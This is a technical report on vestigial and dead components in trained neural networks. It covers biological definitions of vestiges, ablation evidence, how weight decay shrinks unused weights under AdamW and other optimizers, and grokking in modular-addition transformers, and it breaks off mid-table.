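# Vestigial and Dead Structures in Trained Neural Networks

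## What counts as a vestigial or dead part of a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections on example data. Trained networks often contain parts that contribute nothing measurable to their performance. Some of these parts were useful earlier in training, while others never did anything. Biologists call a remnant of something once useful, such as the shrunken eyes of many cave-dwelling animals, a vestige. Researchers who study the insides of networks have borrowed the word, though not always carefully. They call a neuron that never responds to any input a dead neuron.

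### How a network works and how training changes it

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With the common function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the result is

f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b).

This result is the neuron's activation. Neurons in the next layer multiply it by their own weights for that input, which are also the first neuron's outgoing weights.

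Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a shared channel that the other parts read from and write to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while layers of neurons, called MLP layers, process the information at each position. Both add their outputs to the stream, so a researcher can work out the contribution of each head and each neuron separately. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and neurons as its basic units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron's contribution as its activation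 times a fixed vector. That vector is made up of the neuron's outgoing weights, so if they shrink to zero, the neuron has no effect however strongly it fires. In this report, a component is any part that a researcher can study or remove on its own: a neuron, a head, or a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

Training starts from random weights and lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a popular optimizer, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its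 gradients. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the loss. Coupled decay is added to the gradient before the optimizer rescales it, while decoupled decay, used in the optimizer AdamW, shrinks the weights directly. The difference matters for unused parts because Adam's rescaling makes coupled decay strongest on weights with small gradients, as Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) note in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

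Most of the evidence about idle parts comes from checkpoints and ablation. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, which researchers can use to examine the network as it was at those moments. Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measuring what changes.

### Past use and present uselessness

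A component is vestigial if it once helped lower the loss but no longer does. Ablating it in the finished network tests only whether it helps now, so evidence that it once helped has to come from the network's training history, ideally from the same ablation at earlier checkpoints.

It is easy to call a part vestigial without showing that it once had a function. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) calls two layers of a language model vestigial because they make its performance worse, and compares them to the appendix as "present, potentially once functional, currently detrimental". Its only claim about the past is qualified by "potentially", and the explanations it goes on to give (optimization traps, destructive interference, overfitting) would apply equally well to layers that never helped.

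In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths (1993) defines what makes a biological trait vestigial. He starts from the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. The liver stores glycogen and also accommodates liver flukes, but only storing glycogen is its function, because only that helps explain why animals have livers. On this view alone, the appendix would also have a current function, since selection among distant ancestors presumably helps explain why people still have one. Griffiths therefore adds a time limit. A trait is a vestige relative to a past function if, for an "evolutionarily significant" period, it has not contributed to fitness by performing that function. Such a period is long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, a useless trait should have had enough variants to regress significantly.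 A trait is a vestige outright if it is a vestige relative to all its past functions.

The test for a vestige is whether selection for its function has ended, not simply whether it fails to perform that function. A diseased heart pumps badly, but it is malfunctioning rather than vestigial because pumping is still its function. Circumstances can also change temporarily. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) mention the polar bear in a zoo, whose white coat is for camouflage even against gray concrete. Shrinkage is no better as a test, since a useless trait can persist undiminished because no mutation has reduced it or because it has acquired a second use. Darwin thought that bared teeth began as preparation for an attack and persisted as a signal of anger. Griffiths says that in humans the expression is a vestige relative to attack and fully functional as a signal.

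A network has no offspring and belongs to no population, so the biological concept of a vestige does not carry over exactly. Griffiths extends the concept beyond organisms, for example to the shape of a working tool that craftsmen keep reproducing in jade as a votive object. He argues that under any process of selection, the past effects of parts can explain why they are present now. Gradient descent fits this description reasonably well because it adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, so a component's past effect on the loss can explain why the component is there.

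The time limit is harder to apply to networks. It would correspond to the number of training steps an unsupported weight should take to shrink noticeably. Without weight decay, that number may be infinite, because nothing steadily shrinks a harmless leftover. A strict reading of the definition would then imply that such a network contains no vestiges, which seems wrong. It is simpler to call a component a vestige if it once helped to lower the loss, no longer does and is still present, and to state separately how long it has been idle.

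The idea of a vestige relative to one function is still useful, because a neuron could lose one of its uses and keep another. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input, although Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that it contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Sterelny and Griffiths distinguish an adaptation, which is a trait that exists because selection favored it, from an adaptive trait, which raises fitness now. The appendix, which on their account once housed bacteria that break down cellulose, is an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. Reading is the reverse case. It is highly useful in modern societies but is probably a side effect of mental capacities that have not changed in the few thousand years since literacy began to spread. Ablating a component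 in a finished network tests whether it is adaptive in this sense, but not whether it is an adaptation. The adaptationist reading of networks, on which a component is there because it lowers the loss, tends to conflate the two.

The appendix is now a reason to be careful about assuming that a vestigial structure has no present use. In *Correlation between the presence of a cecal appendix and reduced diarrhea severity*, Collard, Bardin and colleagues (2023) examined twenty years of veterinary records for 1,251 primates of 45 species in a French zoo. Severe diarrhea was rarer in species with an appendix, especially early in life, but when diarrhea of all severities was counted together, the difference was not statistically clear. The evidence is weaker than the number of animals suggests, because all the species with an appendix belonged to two branches of the primate tree and all those without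 one belonged to two others. Some other difference between the branches could produce the same pattern.

Byars, Stearns and Boomsma (2026), in *Childhood appendectomy is linked with higher digestive, respiratory, and genitourinary disease risk*, used Danish registers covering up to 1.07 million children. Those whose appendix was removed before age 12 had a higher risk in 23 of 25 disease groups between ages 12 and 30, though the absolute increase was often small (0.58 percentage points for kidney infections), and their risk of inflammatory bowel disease was lower. The children who had the operation may already have differed in some way the registers did not record. Still, an organ that helps mainly during gut infections in childhood would look useless in almost any examination of a healthy adult.

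### Five cases that look alike

If ablating a component of a trained network does not change the average loss, the component may be a vestige, but four other histories would produce the same result.

A dead neuron may never have worked. Unlucky initial weights can make a ReLU neuron's weighted sum negative on every input, and *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) describes such neurons as "born dead". Others die early in training, when a large optimizer step pushes them into that state. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) counts a neuron as dead if it becomes and remains inactive, meaning that it outputs zero on the entire training set. Recovery is difficult because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero also receives a zero gradient on its incoming weights, so gradient descent doesn't correct them. Being dead and being vestigial are separate properties. A neuron that helped for a thousand steps and then became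 inactive is both, while one that was inactive from the start is only dead.

A component can also appear dead because it works on inputs that rarely occur in the test data. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports ablations in several language models, including the Pythia family. Most neurons had almost no effect, but a small number mattered a great deal for rare tokens. What such an experiment can find therefore depends on which tokens are tested. The follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), sampled 25,088 tokens of text and concentrated on rare ones. It left out the very rarest because results for them were inconsistent, so a neuron that affected only those tokens would appear idle.

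Inactivity on a single input is even weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) relays a finding from the interpretability company Goodfire that dropping the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Those neurons are not necessarily dead, since a neuron that is weak on one input may be among the strongest on another.

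Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, illustrate the harm of treating rarely used neurons as unused. They continued training small pretrained image classifiers on a narrower range of content, some of which appeared only rarely, and applied a procedure that deleted neurons the layers above barely used. Deactivating the original neurons instead, so that they could return, preserved 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points more of the rarely used content. The deactivated neurons reactivated ten to twenty times more often on tasks that needed them.

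Backups are harder to detect. In the experiments of *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another attention layer to increase its effect, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablation can therefore make the main component look less important than it is, because something else compensates, and make the backup look idle, because the main component is still there.

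Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the main signal gradually, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a downstream component r to the verdict followed a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is what r contributes without the main signal and γ_r is a fixed coefficient. For 68 of 81 downstream directions the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope pushes against the main signal all the time, and removing the signal merely releases the push. If that is right, many backups are at work in the intact network, where a sensitive enough ablation should find them. But the two terms can nearly cancel at λ = 1, and then the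 component looks inert until someone disturbs its partner.

The remaining possibility is a by-product, an active and orderly component that has never had a use where it appears. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a feature that helps at one position also appears at positions where it doesn't help. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where at any moment some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. They then traced which part of the training signal had built the network's record of those squares. The signal from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero (a 95% interval of −4.69 to 2.74 on their scale), while the signal through shared weights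 was clearly positive (2.93 to 9.91). A smaller part came from pre-caching, in which the network computes something early for use at a later position. Pre-cached features are therefore useful, but a test confined to the next token would miss their use.

| Case | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Vestige | Ablation raises the loss at an earlier checkpoint but not in the finished network, even on rare inputs and with likely partners removed |
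| Unit that never worked | Ablation has no effect at any checkpoint, and the output is zero or carries no information throughout |
| Unit for rare inputs | Ablation raises the loss on one uncommon kind of input |
| Backup | Ablation raises the loss once another component is gone |
| By-product | Ablation where the component seems useless has no effect at any checkpoint, yet the component carries information, and the training signal behind it comes from elsewhere |

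A vestigial component is one that was once useful and no longer is. Past use is easier to show, since it takes only one checkpoint at which ablating the component hurts performance, as with neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class and matter mainly early in training. If a component was useful only between two saved checkpoints, however, it will look as if it never worked. Present uselessness is harder to show because no experiment can test every input with every combination of other components removed. Researchers can report only that the component did nothing on the inputs and combinations they tested.

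### Emptied neurons and surviving ones

Evolution can remove a useless structure entirely, but ordinary training cannot, because the designer fixes the number of neurons and heads before it starts. Jin and Li point out that each one therefore stays for the life of the network and takes computation whether or not it is useful. In one of their networks, more than nine tenths of the neurons in two of the three hidden layers were inactive, yet the computer still calculated all of them at every step. They contrast this with the developing nervous system, which produces far more neurons than it keeps. Neurons that get too little of certain growth factors die.

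Neuroevolution alters a network's wiring by mutation and crossover. In this setting, *Neuroevolutionary Transfer Learning of Deep Recurrent Neural Networks through Network-Aware Adaptation* (2020) labels a node "vestigial" and disables it unless paths connect it to both the inputs and the outputs. This definition depends only on the wiring and doesn't require evidence that the node ever helped.

Training cannot remove a neuron from a fixed architecture, but it can shrink the neuron's weights towards zero. Sager and colleagues call a neuron nearly unused if the length of its outgoing weight vector is less than a tenth of the layer's average. They trained a small network on addition modulo 31, where sums wrap around to 0 at 31. This task is a standard setting for studying grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. With their reference training method,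 about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. Ablating such a neuron changes little because training has already made its outgoing weights small.

Two neurons can thus both have no effect when ablated, yet support opposite conclusions about whether training removes unused structure. If a neuron's weights are near zero, training has removed it as far as a fixed architecture permits, and what remains is comparable to the reduced eyes of a cave animal. An unused neuron with large weights has not been removed, or not yet, and whatever it once computed may still be there to study.

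Weight size can be a misleading measure because a neuron with small outgoing weights may have a large activation. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged. To account for this, Sager and colleagues use a second measure that multiplies the outgoing weights by the neuron's average activation. A dead ReLU neuron can have small or large outgoing weights. Because its activation is zero on every input, neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive any gradient, and apart from leftover momentum in the optimizer, only weight decay can still change them. Without weight decay, they keep the values they had when the neuron died.

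## Theory: how fast unused weights shrink, and what keeps them in place

The fraction of an unused weight left at the end of training depends on the strength of the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of steps after the weight's gradient disappears. With common settings, this fraction ranges from almost 0 to almost 1.

### Half-lives under AdamW

At step t, AdamW changes a weight w according to the rule

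wₜ = (1 − ηλ) wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the decay coefficient, m̂ is a running average of the weight's gradient, v̂ is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Wang and Aitchison (2024) write the rule this way in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, and the major software libraries use the same form.

Suppose the gradient becomes exactly zero. The average m̂ then fades within a few dozen steps, after moving the weight by perhaps a dozen times η. From then on, AdamW only multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. After n steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn) remains, so the half-life is

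n½ ≈ ln 2 / (ηλ) steps.

| Setting | η | λ | Half-life in steps | What remains of an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking experiment | 0.001 | 1 | 693 | 0.005% after 10,000 steps |
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | about 23,000 | 0.6% after 170,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | about 693,000 | 99.9% after 1,000 steps |

The pretraining values are realistic. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) trained its language models with the same η and λ for 170,000 steps, which is more than seven half-lives and enough to erase nearly all of a weight that was unused from the start. But a vestige loses its use partway through training. At a constant learning rate, about 8% of the weight is left at the end if this happens at the midpoint of the run, and 74% if it happens 10,000 steps before the end.

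Sager and colleagues count a neuron as nearly unused when its outgoing weight is below a tenth of the layer's average. A neuron that starts at the average takes 3.3 half-lives to shrink to that threshold, which is 2,300 steps in the grokking setting, 77,000 in pretraining and 2.3 million in fine-tuning.

The meaning of λ depends on which version of the weight decay rule a program uses. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW with a version that does not multiply λ by the base learning rate. In that version, λ = 0.1 would halve an unused weight in under seven steps when the schedule multiplier is 1.

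Wang and Aitchison point out that the same rule makes every AdamW weight a running average of its past updates. An update made n steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−ηλn), so training has to keep renewing even a useful weight. As a rough test, if a component formed early and still has full-sized weights many half-lives later, newer updates have been maintaining it.

### Schedules and current settings

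Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which also weakens the decay in the library version of AdamW. The fraction of an unused weight left is then e^(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) recommends lowering the rate linearly to zero. If we ignore the short warmup, a weight that becomes unused with a fraction f of the run remaining then has a Ση equal to f² times the sum for the whole run. With the pretraining values above as the peak, a weight that becomes unused at the midpoint keeps 53% of its size, compared with 8% at a constant learning rate. A weight that becomes unused in the last tenth keeps at least 97%.

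The weight decay coefficient has hardly changed in years. *Straight to Zero* gives 0.1 as the typical value for language models, and the model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) still uses it. Its learning rate stays at 0.0005 for most of training and then falls to a hundredth of that, which increases the half-life of an unused weight from about 14,000 steps to 1.4 million.

When weight decay is tuned for each run, unused weights shrink more in runs that are longer relative to model size. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models to find the best decay for each combination of model and data size. They measured the decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), as a fraction of the run. The best fraction fell from about 1 at one token per parameter to about 0.01 at a thousand. Their fit gives roughly 0.2 at twenty tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting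 the most out of a fixed amount of computing.

Their learning rate rose for the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly to zero. With that schedule, a weight unused from the start would keep about 61% of its size at one token per parameter, 8% at twenty and almost none at a thousand. But even at a thousand tokens per parameter, a weight that fell out of use in the last tenth of the run would keep more than half its size. The unused weights that remain in a heavily trained model with well-tuned weight decay should therefore come mostly from the end of training.

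Weight decay barely shrinks unused weights in short runs. The small language model in *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) had about 3,500 pretraining steps with λ = 0.1, and even at the peak learning rates this decay would remove less than 6% of an unused weight. Its fine-tuning used no decay, and neither did the fine-tuning runs in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Without decay, a pretrained weight that receives no gradient during fine-tuning keeps its exact value, so its presence in the fine-tuned model is not evidence of whether the model still needs it.

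Some recent models, such as the one described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), use another optimizer, Muon, for most of their weights. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that the update's independent directions have about equal strength. A single weight with a zero gradient can therefore still move. But if the gradient and momentum are zero for a neuron's whole row or column of the matrix, the update there is zero too, and only decay changes those weights. In *Muown* (2026), the best of four decay values for Muon was again 0.1. At that study's learning rate of 0.002, the half-life would be about 3,500 steps if the decay term uses that rate unscaled.

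Not every weight decays. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) exempts biases and scaling factors. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking a weight only when the optimizer's update has the same sign as the weight, meaning that the update also pushes it towards zero. In the formula that *IMU-1* (2026) gives for this rule, an update of exactly zero matches neither sign, so a weight with no gradient would stop shrinking. But the accompanying text describes the aim as continuing to shrink weights that the optimizer is not actively using. Whether a dead neuron's weights shrink under this rule therefore depends on how a program treats an update of zero.

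Language models contain a natural example of weights without gradients. Their vocabularies include tokens that almost never occur in the training text, such as the username fragment "SolidGoldMagikarp". Each token has an input embedding, a list of weights that the model looks up when the token appears. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that if a token never appears, only weight decay can change its input embedding, which tends to zero with decay and otherwise stays at its initial value.

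In the open model OLMo, the size of a token's input embedding closely tracked how often the token occurred in training. This fits the decay arithmetic but does not prove it, because initial values are usually small too. When a model has separate output embeddings, which it uses to score possible next tokens, training still pushes down the scores of unseen tokens at every step. The output embeddings of those tokens therefore receive a steady gradient even if they are useless as representations.

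### From weights to contributions

A neuron's effect on the network fades faster than its weights do. A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v contributes

v · max(0, w·x + b).

If decay multiplies a neuron's w, b and v by the same factor c, its contribution is multiplied by c². The contribution therefore halves every ln 2 / (2ηλ) steps, or about every 11,600 steps in the pretraining example. This applies to a neuron that still fires but gets no gradient because the loss does not depend on its output.

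If the bias is exempt from decay, its sign determines what happens as the incoming weights shrink. If the bias is positive, the neuron's output becomes nearly constant, and its contribution fades only as fast as v. If the bias is negative, the neuron eventually outputs only zero, because the incoming weights become too small to lift the sum above zero.

The same reasoning applies to attention heads. A head's output passes through two weight matrices, so it also shrinks at twice the rate of either matrix. The scores that determine which tokens the head attends to also depend on a product of two matrices. As these scores shrink, the head spreads its attention more evenly over the text.

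### Coupled decay removes unused weights much faster

Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient before Adam rescales it. If the loss contributes nothing, then m̂ is about λw and √v̂ is about λ|w|. Their ratio is 1 or −1, and the rule becomes

wₜ ≈ wₜ₋₁ − η · sign(wₜ₋₁).

The coefficient λ has dropped out, so the weight moves towards zero by about η per step however weak the decay is. It therefore shrinks linearly rather than by a constant proportion. At η = 0.0003, a weight of 0.05 would reach zero in under 200 steps, whereas under decoupled decay it would take 23,000 steps to halve.

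The rate is only nearly constant. After the loss gradient stops, v̂ still includes its old values, which slow the weight's shrinkage for tens or thousands of steps, depending on how quickly the running average decays. As the weight nears zero, v̂ lags behind it, which also slows the shrinkage. Shrinkage stalls once λ|w| is as small as ε.

A weight in regular use shrinks much more slowly, because its large gradients make the denominator large. If its gradients are typically 0.001, with w = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001, coupled decay pulls on it 200 times more weakly than on an unused weight of the same size. Loshchilov and Hutter regarded this unevenness as a defect. They proved that when an optimizer scales the gradients of different weights by different amounts, no coupled coefficient can reproduce decoupled decay. Decoupled decay also reduced their test error on image classification by a relative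 15% or so. For plain gradient descent, the two kinds of decay are equivalent.

The unevenness helps clear out unused parts, though. Decoupled decay, by contrast, shrinks used and unused weights by the same proportion, and the loss then rebuilds the used ones.

### Silent neurons and invariant sets

Weight decay can shrink a dead ReLU neuron, but it rarely revives one. If decay multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by the same positive factor, the weighted sum keeps its sign on every input, so the neuron stays inactive unless the outputs of earlier layers change. If the bias is positive and exempt from decay, the neuron can recover, because the negative part of the sum shrinks until the bias outweighs it. Coupled decay can also change the sign, because it shrinks each weight by roughly the same amount rather than the same proportion.

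*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a neuron stays at zero under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) once its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, provided its activation function outputs zero for an input of zero. SGD estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and the paper uses the term "invariant set" for a set of weight values that SGD cannot leave once it has entered. The gradient on the outgoing weights contains the neuron's activation as a factor, and the gradient on the incoming weights contains the outgoing weights as a factor. Both factors are zero, so neither set of weights can start growing. If only the incoming or only the outgoing weights were zero, SGD could usually make them nonzero again.

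The weight configurations in which two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights form another invariant set. The two neurons receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network effectively has one fewer neuron.

Training noise can even pull a neuron towards these sets. Near an invariant set, the random part of each step is proportional to the distance from the set. Repeated random multiplication tends to shrink a number: raising it by half and then cutting it by half leaves only three quarters. For a single weight θ, Chen and colleagues derive the condition

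L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and D″(0) measures how fast the noise grows with distance from zero. If the second term is large enough, the weight collapses to zero even when a nonzero value would give a lower loss. For a model with one neuron, this happens when the noise outweighs the useful signal in the data. Noise can therefore empty a neuron without any weight decay, and the neuron need not have been useless.

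Chen and colleagues looked for such collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below a tenth of the layer's maximum, and grouped near-identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. In the simple theory, smaller batches should also mean more noise and more collapse, but changing the batch size had complicated effects. The existence of the trap is a mathematical fact, but how often noise drives neurons into it is less certain.

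A neuron near the attracting set can still escape. When the learning rate drops, the noise weakens, and the set may begin to repel the neuron. Under plain SGD, the escape starts slowly because the gradients are tiny. Adam should speed it up because it rescales small but consistent gradients into full-sized steps. Under Adam, a neuron stays as firmly trapped as the theory suggests only if its gradients are exactly zero or well below ε.

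### Normalization can cancel the shrinkage

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √(average of x²),

where the gains gᵢ are learned. Halving every weight that feeds x halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so y does not change. Decay can keep shrinking such weights without altering what the network computes.

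Weight decay does change how the network learns. Because rescaling these weights has no effect on the loss, their gradient is perpendicular to them and changes only their direction. A step of a given size turns smaller weights further. Wang and Aitchison study the extreme case, a network whose output stays the same when all its weights are rescaled together. They prove that two AdamW runs compute the same function throughout training if they have the same product ηλ at every step, the same ratio of learning rate to initial weight size, and ε scaled to match. In such a network, decay affects how long past updates count but not how strong any component is.

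Whether normalization preserves an unused neuron's signal as its weights shrink depends on what the layer averages over. RMSNorm rescales a whole list of numbers together, so if one neuron's weights shrink while the others hold steady, its output still shrinks relative to theirs. Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, rescales each neuron separately, so a neuron with tiny incoming weights can still produce a full-sized signal. Its effect then weakens only if its gain or outgoing weights shrink. DeepSeek-V4 applies RMSNorm directly to the queries, which are compared with keys to compute attention scores, so shrinking a head's query weights need not make its attention more uniform.

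When a normalization layer immediately follows a layer, the size of that layer's weights is an unreliable sign of whether the network uses them. Chou (2025) notes in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* that most layers in the widely used Llama 3 design are not immediately followed by normalization, so the problem is less serious there.

### Where decay stops short of zero

Decay shrinks a weight only until the loss pushes back equally hard. With coupled decay or plain gradient descent, the balance is at

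average gradient = −λw.

The condition is different under AdamW because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size before the decay acts. For a weight to stay in place, the average of m̂/√v̂ has to equal −λw. With λ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.05, this ratio has a magnitude of only 0.005, so a gradient that is almost entirely noise can hold the weight in place indefinitely if its consistent part is half a percent as large as the noise. A weight's survival therefore depends on how consistently it helps rather than how much, and a component could survive on a benefit far too small for an ablation experiment to detect.

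Pure noise also keeps weights above zero. Chou assumes that after long training the updates no longer depend on the current weights, and derives a steady level for the squared length of a layer's weights,

‖w‖² ≈ ηC / (2λ),

where C is the average squared length of an update. For a single AdamW weight with updates of about size 1, the pretraining values give a typical magnitude of √(0.0003/0.2), or about 0.04. Many language models start with weights around 0.02. So an active neuron whose gradients carry no useful information need not fade away. In practice its random output would slightly disturb the network, and the loss would push back against that. Under coupled decay the noise level is lower when gradients are small, because the decay is then a larger part of each update.

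Even rare use can keep a weight from decaying to zero. Suppose a weight gets a gradient once every k steps, always in the same direction, and Adam uses its usual averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.95. Each gradient eventually moves the weight by about 5.8η, and decay removes about ηλkw before the next one. The two balance at w ≈ 5.8/(λk). For λ = 0.1, one use per thousand steps can support a weight of about 0.06. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, each step processed about 65,000 tokens, so this would be one use in 65 million tokens. Real gradients are less consistent, so 0.06 is an upper estimate. Still, the calculation suggests that decay alone does not remove components for rare inputs unless those inputs are extremely rare.

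### Norm minimization after a network has fitted its data

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights. Once the loss reaches zero, the weights can often keep changing gradually through a connected set of these solutions without raising the loss. Weight decay then determines where in this set they go.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyze this for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

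dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the loss. They prove that as λ approaches zero, training splits into two phases. First the weights follow nearly the same path as they would without decay, until they reach a set of solutions where the gradient of F is zero. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they drift along that set in the direction that reduces their total squared size fastest. For ordinary gradient descent, a time of 1/λ corresponds to 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the half-life divided by ln 2.

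Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reached a similar result independently and illustrates it with a model that has just two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits it. Starting from (−1, 1), the model quickly reaches about (0, 2). Decay then moves it slowly to (1, 1), the smallest solution, which adds any two numbers correctly. In the limit of weak decay, the weights along the way are

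w₁ = 1 − e^(−s) and w₂ = 1 + e^(−s),

where s is the time since the fit in units of the decay timescale. The model's output is x₁ + x₂ plus a leftover, e^(−s)(x₂ − x₁). The leftover is zero on the training example, where x₁ = x₂, so the loss cannot act on it. On other inputs it causes errors until decay removes it. It came from the random starting weights and never helped, which makes it a by-product of initialization and not a vestige. The theory treats both kinds alike.

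Boursier and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. They trained a model to fill in the missing half of a 20-by-20 table built from three independent components. The model could represent ten components, and it fitted the known entries almost at once using large amounts of all ten. The seven surplus components began to shrink only after about a hundred times as much training, and the errors on the missing entries fell with them.

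The results depend on strong assumptions. Both proofs require vanishingly weak decay and smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, and neither covers Adam. Musat also assumes squared-error loss. Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights would stay bounded without decay. This rules out classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because they can keep lowering their loss by growing their weights.

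Experiments suggest that the theory applies somewhat more broadly. Small ReLU networks show the same two phases, and in Musat's networks for modular addition, the updates lined up best with the predicted direction during grokking. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, reports grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. Large language models are further from the theory's assumptions, since they usually see most of their data only once and never reach zero loss.

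The theory predicts that training runs of finite length will often leave unused structure behind. How much remains depends mainly on ηλn, where n is the number of steps since the network fitted its data. Most of the unused structure should remain when this product is well below 1, and little should remain when it is 10, unless something other than the training loss keeps it in place. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the time the structure takes to shrink. The memorizing part of a grokking network is an obvious test case, because the network no longer needs it once the general solution works.

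More training does not always remove all unused structure. The proofs guarantee only that the weights approach a point where no small move along the solution set reduces their size to first order. If the weights would have to grow before reaching a smaller solution, the network can keep an inefficient circuit permanently.

Minimizing the total squared weight also does not necessarily minimize the number of components. In Musat's example, decay moved the model from one working weight to two equal ones, because 1² + 1² is less than 0² + 2². For ReLU neurons, two identical neurons that each contribute half as much have the same total squared weight as the single neuron they replace, if each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Norm minimization therefore removes parts that do nothing, but it can keep or create duplicates. A network that has trained for many half-lives may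 have few useless parts and still contain several that could be removed individually with little effect.

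## Experiments on grokking: how much of the memorizing circuit remains

Grokking experiments can test whether weight decay removes a memorizing circuit that a network no longer needs. For small networks that do modular arithmetic, researchers know the formulas for the general method that replaces memorization, so they can subtract its contribution from the network's output and examine what is left.

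### Modular addition and the Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and no normalization layers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1. Each step used all the training pairs at once, so one epoch was one step.

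The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a handful of frequencies w_k = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, its embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). These two values give the position of a clock hand that goes around k times as a runs from 0 to 113. Call the angles of the two inputs x = w_k a and y = w_k b. The attention heads and neurons combine them through the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

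and its counterpart for the sine. The last layers give every candidate answer c a score, or logit:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the strength of frequency k. For the correct answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, at least some of them are smaller.

The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. The sum 100 + 20 illustrates why it needs several. If all five have equal strength, the correct answer and two wrong ones get these scores:

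| Frequency k | Answer 7 (correct) | Answer 104 | Answer 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.962 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.341 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.651 | −0.418 |
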